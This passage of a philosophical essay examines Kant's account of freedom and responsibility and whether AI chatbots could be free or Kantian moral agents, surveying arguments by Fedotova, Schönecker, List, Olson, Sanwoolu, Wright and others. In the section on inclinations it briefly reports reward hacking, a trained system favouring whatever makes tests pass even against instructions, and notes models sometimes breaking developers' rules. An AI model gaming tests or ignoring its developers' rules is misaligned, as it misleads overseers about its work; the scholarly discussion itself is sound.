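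Vilhauer classes Kant as an incompatibilist about responsibility, and the turnspit passage is strong evidence for this. Kant can seem to be a *compatibilist*, someone who thinks that people can be free and responsible even if natural causes fully determine what they do, because he holds both that every observable action has determining causes and that people are responsible. A philosopher could keep Kant's categorical imperative, drop transcendental freedom, and say that the borrower can tell the truth because she would tell it if she chose to. Haji concedes that on this reading of "can" it is doubtful that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. The resulting theory may be easier to believe than Kant's, but he called this kind of freedom a subterfuge.

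Kant prefers to rest the belief in freedom on practical grounds. We need the belief to regard ourselves as under obligation and other people as responsible, and he thinks this justifies holding it as long as it contains no contradiction and conflicts with nothing we know. Even the fact of reason, as Pereboom interprets it, gives us a presupposition for moral deliberation, not theoretical knowledge. Pereboom questions whether the absence of contradiction is enough. The idea that beings from another planet will enslave humanity within a year involves no contradiction, but he cannot take it seriously enough to act on it. He adds that if obligation requires freedom, we have to actually be free, and believing that we are will not make the obligation real.

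The practical argument is weakest when it is used to justify punishment. Kant holds that a society about to dissolve should first execute its last murderer, only because he deserves it. Pereboom imagines the murderer protesting that natural causes determined what he did. The court would have to answer that it has no evidence he was free, but that the idea of his freedom contains no contradiction and the court needs to believe in it to justify executing him. This does not justify killing him. Pereboom would replace such punishment with moral protest, which aims to protect people, reform the wrongdoer and repair relationships.

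Pereboom thinks that even obligation may not require transcendental freedom, whereas Vilhauer thinks the possibility that we are free is enough to support "ought" and to give people credit for acting well. But for Vilhauer, retribution requires knowledge that the person was free. Notes from one of Kant's lecture courses contain a similar demand, that a judgement of guilt must rest on certainty or the accused suffers an injustice. Vilhauer offers his view as a revision of Kant, who thought in 1788 that the moral law had established our freedom. It is the most reasonable of these replies, because wrongly believing that I can keep my promise does little harm, but a prisoner may die because others wrongly believed he was free.

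### What no observation could show

Studying a person more closely cannot show that she acted freely. Kant says that no experience can give us an example of transcendental freedom, because everything we experience happens in time and so must have an earlier cause. If psychologists examined a borrower for years and found no cause for her decision to tell the truth, they should conclude, on Kant's principles, that they had overlooked one.

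Predicting a person's lie an hour before she told it would not settle whether she was free. Kant compares calculating a person's conduct to calculating an eclipse, and he says that someone whose conduct we could calculate might still be free. He expects every action to have a complete natural explanation, so finding one cannot count against freedom.

Looking into herself gives the borrower no advantage, since she sees only appearances there too. In a footnote to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says that nobody can discover how much of an action, even their own, comes from freedom and how much from nature or a fortunate temperament, so nobody can judge it with perfect justice.

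Kant says that our reason cannot explain why the intelligible character produces one empirical character and not another. Deligiorgi explains that when Ulrich objected that such freedom was mere chance, he relied on Leibniz's demand for a reason why something is so "and not otherwise". The everyday explanation, that the borrower lied because she needed money, does not meet this demand. It would work equally well if she were not free, so we cannot use it to decide whether she is.

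This makes it harder for Kant to say which beings are free. He writes that in lifeless and merely animal nature we find no reason to think of any capacity except one that the senses determine. His theory supports only this claim about what we have reason to believe, not a stronger one. Predictable behaviour cannot show that a dog lacks transcendental freedom, since it would not show that we lack it. If Kant is right about the fact of reason, the borrower can infer her own freedom from her consciousness of the moral law. She cannot observe that consciousness in anyone else, so when she treats the lender as free, she assumes more than his conduct could prove.

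## Whether a machine could have this freedom

The borrower cannot prove that other people are free, the lender included, but she can hardly deal with them without assuming it. It is less clear what she should assume about a machine. Suppose she asks a chatbot to draft a letter promising repayment by a date she knows she will miss, and it declines, as an honest friend might, because the letter would deceive the lender.

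Most philosophers who apply Kant's ethics to machines think the friend could be free but the chatbot could not. Some of their arguments assume that a machine follows rules a programmer has written out, which isn't true of the language models behind today's chatbots. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions improve. They then train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer, so nobody has to write a rule about letters to lenders.

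### A law that comes from the makers

The most common argument starts from where a machine gets its principles. Fedotova (2023), in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral Agent*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A will is autonomous only if it gives itself its law.
2. A machine gets the law on which it acts from its makers.
3. So a machine is heteronomous.
4. A heteronomous being acts neither freely nor morally.
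5. So a machine acts neither freely nor morally.

Fedotova compares a machine to Vaucanson's flute player, whose movements ultimately depend on someone else's power, however spontaneous they might feel to it. In her view, a machine's goals are those of the people who built it, and anything it does that they did not intend is an error for them to correct, not a sign that it has a will.

She writes about programmers who fail to foresee what their program will do, which suits written code better than a trained model, but her argument doesn't depend on written rules. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker say that a robot's moral law would come from what Kant calls "an alien hand" whether engineers built it in or the robot learned it from experience.

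But other people and natural processes shape human beings too. The borrower's parents taught her to be honest, and evolution gave her a brain that could learn the lesson. Fedotova notices this difficulty when she discusses Barbara Herman's view that people need moral training before they can recognise a moral problem. She asks whether such training would put a person's will under outside influence from the start, and answers that awareness of the moral law has to come from within. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens her argument against machines. If a person can go through moral training and still become aware of the law from within, training does not by itself make a being heteronomous. We would need another reason to think a machine could not become aware of the law in the same way.

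Kant also believed that God made human beings and could create free beings, so having a maker cannot be enough to rule out freedom. Why a being accepts its law seems to matter more. A pupil may first believe that seven eights are fifty-six because her teacher told her, but once she can work it out she no longer relies on the teacher. Benossi and Bernecker adopt an account of autonomy from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek that allows for this. On this account, we are autonomous because we make the moral law binding on ourselves, not because we invent it. Benossi and Bernecker think that robots seem unable to do this. They may be right, but their claim concerns how a robot relates to its law, and the law's origin does not establish it.

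Developers who dislike the chatbot's refusal can retrain it until it writes the letter, which is more control than any parent has over a child. If somebody could rewrite the borrower's values overnight, we would doubt that her decisions were her own. But this doubt applies to any person or machine whose values others can rewrite, and it is weaker for a machine whose makers have stopped altering it.

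### Maxims of its own

In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers proposed that a machine might derive duties from the categorical imperative, since the procedure requires no emotion or special moral intuition. He thought a machine would have an advantage over people because it would not suffer from weakness of will and so would do what it had worked out it ought to do.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, reply that such a machine would leave out most of what Kant means by moral agency. Their argument has these steps:

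1. A Kantian moral agent has maxims of her own and can turn them into universal laws.
2. In doing so she faces a conflict between her inclinations and the law, and she can choose the law.
3. A machine does not go through this conflict.
4. So a machine has no will, and therefore no autonomy.

Powers imagined that programmers would supply the machine with its moral categories, and such a machine would have no maxims of its own. A system that learns is different. A language model given a broad task can set intermediate aims that nobody specified, and it can state a principle and consider what would happen if everyone acted on it. Chakraborty and Bhuyan allow that a machine might acquire practical reason by learning and base its moral decisions on it. They still deny that it would have a will, because it would not experience the conflict between duty and inclination. Their conclusion therefore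 covers machines without hand-written rules too, but it depends on the claim that freedom requires this conflict.

That claim is too strong for Kant, who thinks that God's will is free even though God has no inclinations to overcome. If a machine had no conflict between duty and inclination, the moral law might not be a command for it, but the machine could still be free.

The first premise raises a difficulty. When the chatbot writes that it will not help to deceive the lender, that sentence may not state the principle that produced the refusal. Its makers may have trained it to produce such sentences along with refusals. Kant thinks people's real motives are hidden in much the same way. But even if the chatbot's sentence were accurate, running the universal-law test would not show that the chatbot is bound by the result, since the superb reasoner with no idea of duty could run it too. Chakraborty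 and Bhuyan quote Powers as saying that machines might make the capacity to reason morally look independent of an autonomous will. For Kant, a being with only that capacity would have no duties.

### Feeling bound by the law

Schönecker, writing in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a computer might be able to check whether a maxim could be a universal law. He denies that it could understand the result as a command:

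1. A being that may stray from the moral law can recognise the law as binding only through the feeling of respect.
2. There can be no feeling unless somebody feels it.
3. A computer feels nothing.
4. So a computer cannot recognise the law as binding, and it has no practical reason.

This argument applies whether the computer follows written rules or has learned from examples. Its first premise, however, depends on a disputed reading of Kant. Schönecker thinks that we learn through reason what we ought to do, and through respect that we really ought to do it. But Kant also describes respect as an effect of recognising the law, which suggests that the recognition comes first. If so, a being without feelings might recognise the law and act on it through something other than respect. God would be such a being, and Schönecker admits that it is not easy to explain how a holy will can act for the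 sake of the law without moral feelings.

In the same volume, Benossi and Bernecker point out that we may hold psychopaths responsible for their actions despite their missing or abnormal emotions, but we do not hold babies responsible even though their emotions are normal. Fedotova replies that feeling can be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient. On her view, anyone who has the moral law will feel respect as a result. Respect is therefore a sign that a being has the law, and a machine that lacked respect would also lack the law.

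Schönecker uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson to argue that computers have no feelings. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which she could not have known from the physical facts alone. Schönecker argues that a computer is different because we can know everything about what it is made of and how it works, and there is nothing it is like to be one.

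But if Schönecker is right about Mary's case, we could not conclude from all the physical facts about a computer that it has no experiences. He also concedes that if minds evolved out of matter, one could possibly arise in a computer. He considers this very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with even a single living cell. In his view, we have no more reason to think that a computer has a mind than that a sewing machine does. Even if he is right, this shows only that practical reason in a computer is improbable, whereas he claims in his chapter's title that practical reason "cannot be artificial".

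Schönecker also argues that even if computers turned out to have feelings, they could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason, and reason is not a natural thing. But human bodies, like computers, are natural things, and Kant says that nobody can explain how reason produces a feeling in a human being. Without such an explanation, it is hard to see how anyone could know that reason can do this in a brain but not in a computer.

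### Nothing for duty to oppose

Human beings pursue their own happiness, which sometimes conflicts with duty, so duty constrains them. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that an AI system instead serves its user's happiness. Programmers choose the system's commands because they expect the results to please people, and the system cannot choose whether to carry out those commands. Manna and Nath conclude that the system's good actions are amoral, because even if they conform to duty, as the shopkeeper's fixed prices do, the system does not perform them from duty. They add that a programmer who tried to code the categorical imperative would turn it into a hypothetical one, since the system would follow it as a means to the goals people had given it.

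Their observation about happiness supports a more general argument. Duty can constrain only a being that wants something duty might forbid. A machine wants nothing for itself, so duty cannot constrain it.

Of the five arguments, this one relies most on hand-written rules. Manna and Nath describe AI agents as systems that cannot go beyond their initial programming, but training can leave a system with tendencies that its makers did not write or want. For example, a system rewarded whenever the software it writes passes a set of tests may come to favour whatever makes the tests pass, even when its instructions forbid the method. Benossi and Bernecker give a simpler example, in which a self-driving car's rule to protect human life conflicts with a lower-level rule to keep its passengers comfortable. They take such conflicts as a reason to compare robots with human beings rather than with God.

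These tendencies are inclinations in Kant's sense only if the machine finds something agreeable, which again raises the question of whether it feels anything. But the general argument is no longer convincing, because a being that recognised the moral law and persistently tended to depart from it would seem to need an "ought", whether or not the tendency was pleasant.

### A machine that could not break its rules

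Powers's ideal machine would always do what it ought to, so it might seem to resemble a holy will. It might also resemble the turnspit, which only turns. The better comparison depends on why the machine cannot break its rules.

Suppose a machine's rules forbid false promises, and engineers replace this rule with one that requires false promises whenever they are advantageous, without changing the machine's ability to reason. If the machine now makes false promises as reliably as it used to avoid them, it never avoided them because they were wrong. It did what its current rule required, and in this respect it resembles the turnspit. A holy will would not follow the new rule, because its understanding of why lying is wrong rules out lying. The same test works for human beings. If an employer orders an honest clerk to deceive customers, the clerk's instructions have changed, but she can still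 see that the order is wrong.

Schönecker reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that holy beings will what is right for the sake of the moral law, whereas a computer has no will and does nothing for the sake of anything. Benossi and Bernecker note that God and the angels, unlike robots, are not objects we can experience, though they allow that this difference may be accidental. Language models do not fit either description well. They sometimes break rules their developers want them to follow, and sometimes refuse an instruction that conflicts with what they learned earlier. The engineers' test is harder to apply to them because a refusal might come from understanding or from earlier training that the new instruction failed to override.

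### Sampling and choosing

Language models usually produce their answers partly at random. The model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the program then draws one. Developers can restrict the draw to the most likely tokens, or remove the randomness by always taking the most likely one. With the randomness switched on, the borrower might send the same request on Monday and Tuesday and get a refusal the first time and her letter the second.

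This might look like an ability to do otherwise. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, answers that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". Kant, who also denied that freedom is a kind of randomness, would agree. Keshet makes this point as part of a larger argument:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to an action and answer for it is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
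3. Being this kind of agent is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their actions as their own.
5. So language models lack free will and are not morally responsible.

A thermometer illustrates the second premise. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks that a language model's sentences likewise have meaning only for the people who read them. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several possible answers. They pick an answer because it is likely or consistent, or because it does well on a scoring procedure that someone else supplies. He denies that this amounts to weighing reasons. As part of his evidence, he notes that a model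 may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding.

Keshet's argument is about trained systems rather than hand-written rules, but it still needs a small correction. He says that developers do not use sampling during training, but they now commonly train reasoning models by having them sample many answers and rewarding the good ones. Such a model has learned more than which words people tend to write next. This doesn't prove that the model understands anything, but it makes it harder to infer from its training that it doesn't.

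The point about randomness is correct, but it matters less than whether the model weighed reasons in arriving at its probabilities. If the model gives refusal a probability of 99.9 per cent, the final draw hardly matters, and the question about reasons would remain even if the developers switched off the randomness. Keshet answers that the whole process is statistical selection. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that we can describe the same system at different levels. A human being is a collection of cells passing electrical and chemical signals, but it is also true that she voted as she did for a reason. Similarly, an accurate description of a model's calculations does not show that a description in terms of beliefs and goals is false. List cites research by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form stable internal representations of places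 and dates. He takes this as some evidence that the models have states that work like beliefs.

Keshet can reply that such states guide the model without meaning anything to it. But then his argument depends on a kind of meaning that no amount of competent behaviour would demonstrate, and he would have to explain how we know that anything has this meaning for other people.

### Three conditions for free will

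List thinks that free will in a machine is much less far-fetched than most people suppose. On his account, a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency*: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

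A judge has these conditions in mind when she holds a competent adult responsible for signing a contract but excuses a sleepwalker. To decide whether a machine meets them, List proposes asking whether we can best explain its behaviour by supposing that it does. Economists explain what consumers buy by supposing that the consumers had several options and compared them. If we have to explain a machine's behaviour in the same way, we have good reason to think that it has options too.

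List argues that a computer running a deterministic program can still have alternatives, because determinism at one level of description does not imply determinism at another. Suppose the chatbot has read the borrower's request and aims to be both helpful and honest. Many different arrangements of electrical states could underlie this condition, and some might lead to a refusal while others lead to the letter. The exact arrangement allows only one outcome, but the chatbot's beliefs and goals, described at the level of agency, leave both open. List thinks this level is the one that matters for free will.

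List would ascribe free will to a system only when explaining it as an agent is clearly better than the alternatives. This limit keeps his account from applying to almost everything. We can describe a chess computer as an agent that chooses the best move, but we can explain it just as well as a device that turns each board position into the next, so List does not ascribe free will to it, or to a thermostat.

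In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) goes further and claims that some existing systems meet all three conditions. He considers agents that combine a language model with memory and components for planning and carrying out actions. Such an agent can set its own goals, plan how to reach them, and revise its tactics in response to what happens. According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, his examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the capacities of present-day unmanned aircraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that to understand and predict the latest agents, "we need to assume they have free will".

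Martela says these agents have *functional* free will, which he distinguishes from *physical* free will. List rejects the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. He also says he aims to provide a framework, not to show that any current system is free.

Kant would regard this freedom as comparative. List says that free will cannot require control over everything that formed an agent's character, because then nobody could have it. But List's alternatives do not remove Kant's complaint about the turnspit, because they appear when we leave out the details of the machine's physical state, and those details still follow from earlier events. A language-model agent can respond to new information in ways that a turnspit cannot, and this may be all that a judge needs to know, but this ability still falls short of the power to begin a series of events.

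List's conditions also leave out the moral law. The superb reasoner with no idea of duty would meet all three, since it has goals, considers alternatives and acts on its conclusions. List can accept this because he thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. He thinks great apes probably have free will but lack that capacity. On Kant's account, a machine with free will in List's sense but no capacity for moral thought would have no moral obligations.

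### Whether a truly autonomous machine would be ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, start from a more Kantian idea of freedom. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human control. Hooker and Kim call this mere independence and argue that genuine autonomy includes ethics:

1. An autonomous action is behaviour that we can explain by the agent's reasons as well as by physical causes.
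2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is an action because one does it for a reason, even if a weak one, whereas a hiccup has only a cause. The third premise rests on the idea that a reason that justifies an action for one agent justifies it for every agent in the same situation. If a machine lies because deceiving people is convenient, its reason fails this requirement, just as the borrower's maxim fails Kant's test. Hooker and Kim conclude that the machine's reasons contradict each other and so cannot explain what it did.

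The test works only if it is applied to the machine's real reason for acting. Hooker and Kim describe a self-driving ambulance with instructions to use its siren for patients who are not in danger, but only between certain places at certain hours. Each instruction is so narrow that other drivers would still make way even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all of them is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would learn to ignore sirens. The real reason is harder to find in a trained system. Hooker and Kim say that the output of a neural network, which learns by adjusting numbers, causes a robot's behaviour but is not a reason for it. To be autonomous, the robot would also have to produce reasons and test them. They think such a robot would be extremely difficult to build, though it would not need feelings.

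Hooker and Kim require more of a machine than List does, because they say it must act on reasons that could hold for everyone. This requirement resembles Kant's positive freedom, but they hardly address negative freedom, the independence from earlier causes that Kant thought obligation required. They admit that looking at an action in two ways may not fully solve the problem of determinism, and on their account a machine can be autonomous even if physical causes determine everything it does.

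Their conclusion also revives the problem that Reinhold and Sidgwick raised, because a borrower who lies would not have acted autonomously and so would seem to escape blame. Another problem is that a machine could reason like the egoist, who admits that others have the same reason to lie but hopes they do not act on it. Such a machine would have reasons that explain what it does and would still deceive us.

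### One standard for people and machines

Schönecker gives a much shorter argument against free machines in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*. Moral obligation requires freedom from natural causes, he writes, and the laws of physics determine what computers do. But on Kant's view natural laws also determine all observable human conduct, and only his distinction between appearances and things in themselves makes room for freedom. Since we cannot know things in themselves, we cannot know that a free cause underlies a human being's actions or that none underlies a computer's. So if Kant's distinction allows the borrower to be free even though natural laws determine her conduct, the computer might be free too.

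We may still have better grounds for believing in the freedom of other people. According to Kant, the borrower knows that she is free because she is conscious of the moral law. Other people have bodies, needs and childhoods like hers, so she can reasonably suppose that they are conscious of it too. The chatbot resembles her mainly in what it writes, and it would write about duty whether or not it was conscious of any, because it learned from text by people who discuss duty. Children also learn moral language from others, but the first people to speak of duty could not have copied it from anyone. A machine's statements about obligation would be much stronger evidence that it was conscious of the law if the texts it was trained on never mentioned obligation.

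We also have a practical reason to treat people as free, because we could hardly make promises to one another or hold anyone to account otherwise. We can use a chatbot, however, without taking any view of its freedom. This difference explains why we assume that people are free, but it does not show that they are or that machines are not.

Kant holds that any being that can act only under the idea of freedom is free in a practical respect, whatever theoretical philosophy can prove. This principle does not exclude machines, but it concerns how an agent must think of itself when it decides what to do. Martela's claim that we must assume an agent's freedom to predict its behavior is therefore not enough to show that a machine meets Kant's condition.

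A machine can easily produce the sentence "I am free", so what it says about itself would not show that it must think this way. Showing that it cannot skip the process of deciding would not help either. Korsgaard imagined a person who knows that a device controls her decisions and still has to make up her mind. Similarly, a chatbot's developers could switch off the randomness, run an exact copy to find out how it will answer the borrower, and tell it the result, and it would still have to produce an answer. But a calculator also has to go through its steps when we already know the sum, and we do not conclude that it regards the question as open.

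Kant's account of judgement suggests a better test: whether a machine can distinguish its own judgements from influences that bypass them. A juror who learns that a drug would have produced her verdict regardless of the evidence can no longer treat the verdict as her own. Suppose a chatbot advises a lender to reject an application, and its developers then show it that a hidden instruction would have produced the same advice regardless of what the application contained. The chatbot might withdraw the advice and read the application again. If it did this reliably, even with kinds of interference absent from its training, it would be making the distinction. If it abandoned good advice just as readily whenever somebody falsely claimed to have interfered, its withdrawals would be much weaker evidence of that ability.

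Passing this test would be evidence that a machine must regard its reason as the source of its judgements. It would not show that the machine has a will, because reason might guide its judgements without ever moving it to act, as a follower of Hume would point out. We would also need to see the machine act on a conclusion about what it ought to do when its training and instructions favoured something else. Even then, a critic could suggest that a hidden habit explained the action, as Kant suspects a hidden self-love in people who believe they act from duty.

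If a machine passed such tests in many unfamiliar situations, and its makers could not find a simpler explanation for the results, it would be hard to justify denying it the practical freedom that Kant grants to every rational being with a will. Nothing current systems say about duty comes close to establishing that they have this freedom. The tests could not prove that the machine's choices were not determined by earlier causes, but no test could prove that of the borrower's choices either.

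## Machines that follow duty without being free

If the chatbot that refuses to write the borrower's letter is not free, it cannot refuse from duty, but its conduct may still match what duty requires. That may be all the lender cares about. Kant's ethics would still be useful for such a machine if the categorical imperative could guide its conduct without obligating it.

### The lying promise as a computation

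Powers thought a machine could follow duty without being free when he proposed his maxim-testing machine in 2006. In the reprinted version, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), he asks only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation". He adds that this is no criticism of the machine, because a great many human beings may do no better.

Powers, in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three accounts of how the test works:

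- *Mere consistency*: the machine deduces actions from facts by ordinary logic.
- *Commonsense practical reasoning*: the machine uses nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. A lender who expects a customer to repay, for example, drops that expectation on learning that he is bankrupt.
- *Coherency*: the machine reasons much as people do in belief revision, when they fit a new belief into what they already accept.

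In an earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers worried that the consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. The borrower's maxim isn't obviously contradictory, because people often do get money by making false promises. A machine can find a contradiction in it only if the machine also knows how lending works.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, states the knowledge that the test needs. Olson writes the universal-law formula in a formal logic and applies it to Karli, who wants money to travel and is thinking of making her friend Jan a false promise to repay. Olson replaces the names in her maxim with variables, so the universal law reads: everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. The proof uses three background facts:

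1. Somebody besides Karli wills to have money to travel.
2. Promising to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes the promise.
3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the universal law, everyone who wants to travel makes a false promise to get the money. Lenders therefore believe nobody, and promising no longer gets anyone money. Karli wills a world where her false promise cannot get her the money, but by acting on her maxim she also wills that it can. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

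Kant reaches the same verdict, but Olson's third fact is false, since lending survives many dishonest borrowers. It also makes the universal law unnecessary, because if a single false promise destroyed all trust, Karli's own would defeat her plan even if nobody else copied it. Olson, citing Powers, acknowledges that promising survives occasional defeats, and plans to add expressions such as "few" and "most" to the logic. The machine would then need an economic estimate of how many false promises lenders can tolerate. The second fact has exceptions too, because a pawnbroker will lend to someone whose promise he doesn't believe.

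Olson also assumes that somebody has already described the maxim properly. If Karli murders a rival for a job, she also destroys a collection of cells, and a maxim of destroying cells might pass the test. Olson cites Herman and O'Neill for the view that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgement. But the logic was meant to reduce the need for people to supply such judgement.

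Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent people from tailoring them. Otherwise Karli could resolve to lie only on her fortieth birthday to lenders called Jan, and lending would survive if everyone did the same. But some circumstances matter morally, and without them the logic cannot distinguish breaking an ordinary promise from breaking one extracted by threats.

### Guidance without moral agency

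Sanwoolu (2025) thinks a different kind of machine can handle such circumstances. She accepts that AI systems cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense, but denies that they need to be. A child may tell the truth only because her parents told her to, and her conduct still agrees with a moral principle she doesn't yet understand. Sanwoolu proposes treating AI systems similarly, as "morally constrained" but not morally accountable.

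Sanwoolu uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor. An *explicit* ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to guide its behaviour, while a *full* ethical agent can also make ethical judgements and justify them. She places Powers's machine in the explicit class and reserves moral agency for full ethical agents.

Her main concern is how a machine could form a maxim. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that causing pain is wrong, but may not be if the pain is a legal punishment, and is wrong again if the court convicted the prisoner unjustly. The universal-law formula tests a maxim that someone has already formulated, but it doesn't determine which of these facts the maxim should include.

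Sanwoolu replies that Kant leaves this to *practical judgement*, the capacity to recognise which rule a situation falls under and to revise the rule if necessary. Suppose you have promised Toby $5,000 and think you should always keep your promises. You then consider that you made this promise under duress. You revise your maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, test it again, and find that everyone could act on it.

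Sanwoolu argues that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a functional equivalent of this capacity. A transformer uses *self-attention*, which calculates how much each word in a passage matters to the others. For example, "lies" means different things in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down", and the model uses the neighbouring words to separate the two meanings. She compares this with judgement, which places a particular case under a general concept.

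To illustrate her claim, she asked Google's chatbot Gemini in 2024 to apply the categorical imperative to Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first produced a maxim of using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and concluded that it failed. Asked for other possible maxims, it offered three:

| Harry's possible maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use whatever appliances he has, however inefficient | Likely fails |
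| Use this oven because he cannot afford a better one | Might pass or fail |
| Use it this once, while working towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu interprets Gemini's reference to what Harry can afford as simulated sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. She concedes that Gemini reasoned about consequences rather than about what Harry could will, and that its answers are not evidence of moral deliberation.

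Recognising two meanings of "lies" is much less demanding than recognising that threats can cancel a promise. A language model may be able to do both, but self-attention doesn't establish that it can, and one story about an oven is very little evidence. We would have to test the model on many unfamiliar cases.

Gemini's answers also illustrate the harder problem of identifying which maxim to test. They describe Harry's baking of one loaf in four ways and give different verdicts, and the story doesn't settle which maxim was his. Harry still acted on one of them, even if he is mistaken about which. If a machine has no maxim of its own, no such fact determines which description of its conduct should be tested, so it could always choose one that passes.

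Sanwoolu suggests training a system by *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which it infers the goals behind the behaviour it observes. The system would observe how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims. But if it observed only her actions, it could not distinguish her from Kant's shopkeeper, who acts the same way as long as honesty is profitable. It might therefore learn the shopkeeper's policy, and nobody would notice until honesty became unprofitable.

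### A formula addressed to a will

Sanwoolu chooses the universal-law formula because Kant's other formulas refer to humanity or autonomy, and she thinks this one gives the same results without requiring either. But this formula refers to a will, since it tells us to act only on a maxim we can *will* as universal law. How much this matters depends on why a maxim fails the test.

A false promise fails Kant's universal law test because it relies on the practice of promising, which would collapse if everyone made false promises. A machine can follow a plan that relies on such a practice, and anyone who knows the relevant facts can check whether the plan would still work if everyone followed it. A maxim of never helping others fails the test only because a person who may need help cannot consistently will a world in which no one helps.

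Olson's proof for this case assumes that a being must be alive to will anything, and that it stays alive only if others help it. Neither assumption fits a chatbot, so the proof would yield no contradiction if a chatbot adopted a policy of never helping anyone. Similarly, Sanwoolu says that Harry could not will that everyone waste resources, because he would often need those resources himself. This reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, which doesn't need resources such as bread.

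The logic also produces a strange duty. Olson proves that Karli may not refuse all help to others in order to have time for leisure, and then derives that she must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. The derivation reverses the action but keeps the purpose. Kant would hardly recognise this as a duty of beneficence, since Karli would be helping others as a means to her own free time.

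We could avoid some of these problems by having the machine check what a human being could will. The formula would then refer to a human will, not the machine's. It makes more sense for the developer to apply the formula herself. She can ask whether she could will that everyone who builds a chatbot let it write false promises on request. The question is barely hypothetical for her, because every copy of her chatbot will follow the policy she trains into it. If many borrowers used it, lenders might soon distrust any well-written letter.

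This helps with a disagreement that Sanwoolu reports. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that duty-based standards do not apply to AI systems because such standards require moral agency. They are right that an unfree chatbot cannot violate a duty, but Sanwoolu is also right that people can build chatbots to meet duty-based standards. Designers can use the formula as a specification for the machine, though it is a command only for the people who build and use the machine.

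### Rightful machines

In Kim and Schönecker's volume, Ava Thomas Wright focuses on Kant's *duties of right*, which, unlike duties of virtue, other people may rightfully enforce. A person can fulfil them from any motive, so a debtor who pays only because she fears the courts has still met her duty. The law also defines a contract by outward signs, such as an offer and its acceptance. Wright therefore expects machines to need much less moral judgement to apply duties of right than to apply duties of virtue.

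Wright contrasts this approach with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people said online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most preferred to save five people instead of one, but they also tended to favour the young over the old, people of higher status over people of lower, and the fit over the overweight. Wright says that cars programmed to act on such preferences would be immoral machines, because people are moral equals.

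Kant calls an action right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and he holds that no individual has the authority to settle disputed rights for everyone else. Wright infers that a legitimate public authority must settle them, and that a machine should follow its laws instead of anyone's private ethical opinions. These laws must form a consistent system, so Wright considers nonmonotonic logic and belief revision, which Powers also considered, and suggests that belief revision may be preferable.

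A chatbot built to this standard would refuse to write the borrower's letter, because deceiving a lender to get a loan is fraud. But it might invent an excuse for missing a friend's dinner, a lie that usually isn't a crime. Wright would probably accept this, since the aim is to keep machines from managing people's lives according to contested ethical ideals.

Kant defines obligation as the necessity of a free action, so even legal obligations, which can be met from any motive, require freedom. The borrower who pays out of fear has a legal duty to pay because she is free. An unfree machine that always follows the law has no legal duties, just as a lock has no duty to the owner whose property it protects. Wright's standard is therefore most convincing as an account of what makers owe to the people their machines affect.

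### Tonkens's dilemma

With this proposal, Wright also responds to the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who argued in 2009 that trying to build a Kantian moral agent goes wrong whether or not the machine is free.

If a machine isn't free, its rules determine everything it does, so it is not a moral agent in Kant's sense. Tonkens gives the example of a military robot that could not hold its fire once it had received sound orders to shoot.

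White's *Autonomous Reboot* describes three problems that Tonkens finds with creating a free machine. The machine could act immorally, whereas machine ethicists want one that never does. Its makers would violate the categorical imperative by creating it merely as a means. It would also deserve respect and rights comparable to ours, which Tonkens thinks we should by default refuse to grant to machines.

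A machine that follows duty without being free poses little problem for Sanwoolu or Wright, because neither claims that the machine is a Kantian moral agent. White also sets this case aside, reasoning that people would continue to direct such machines.

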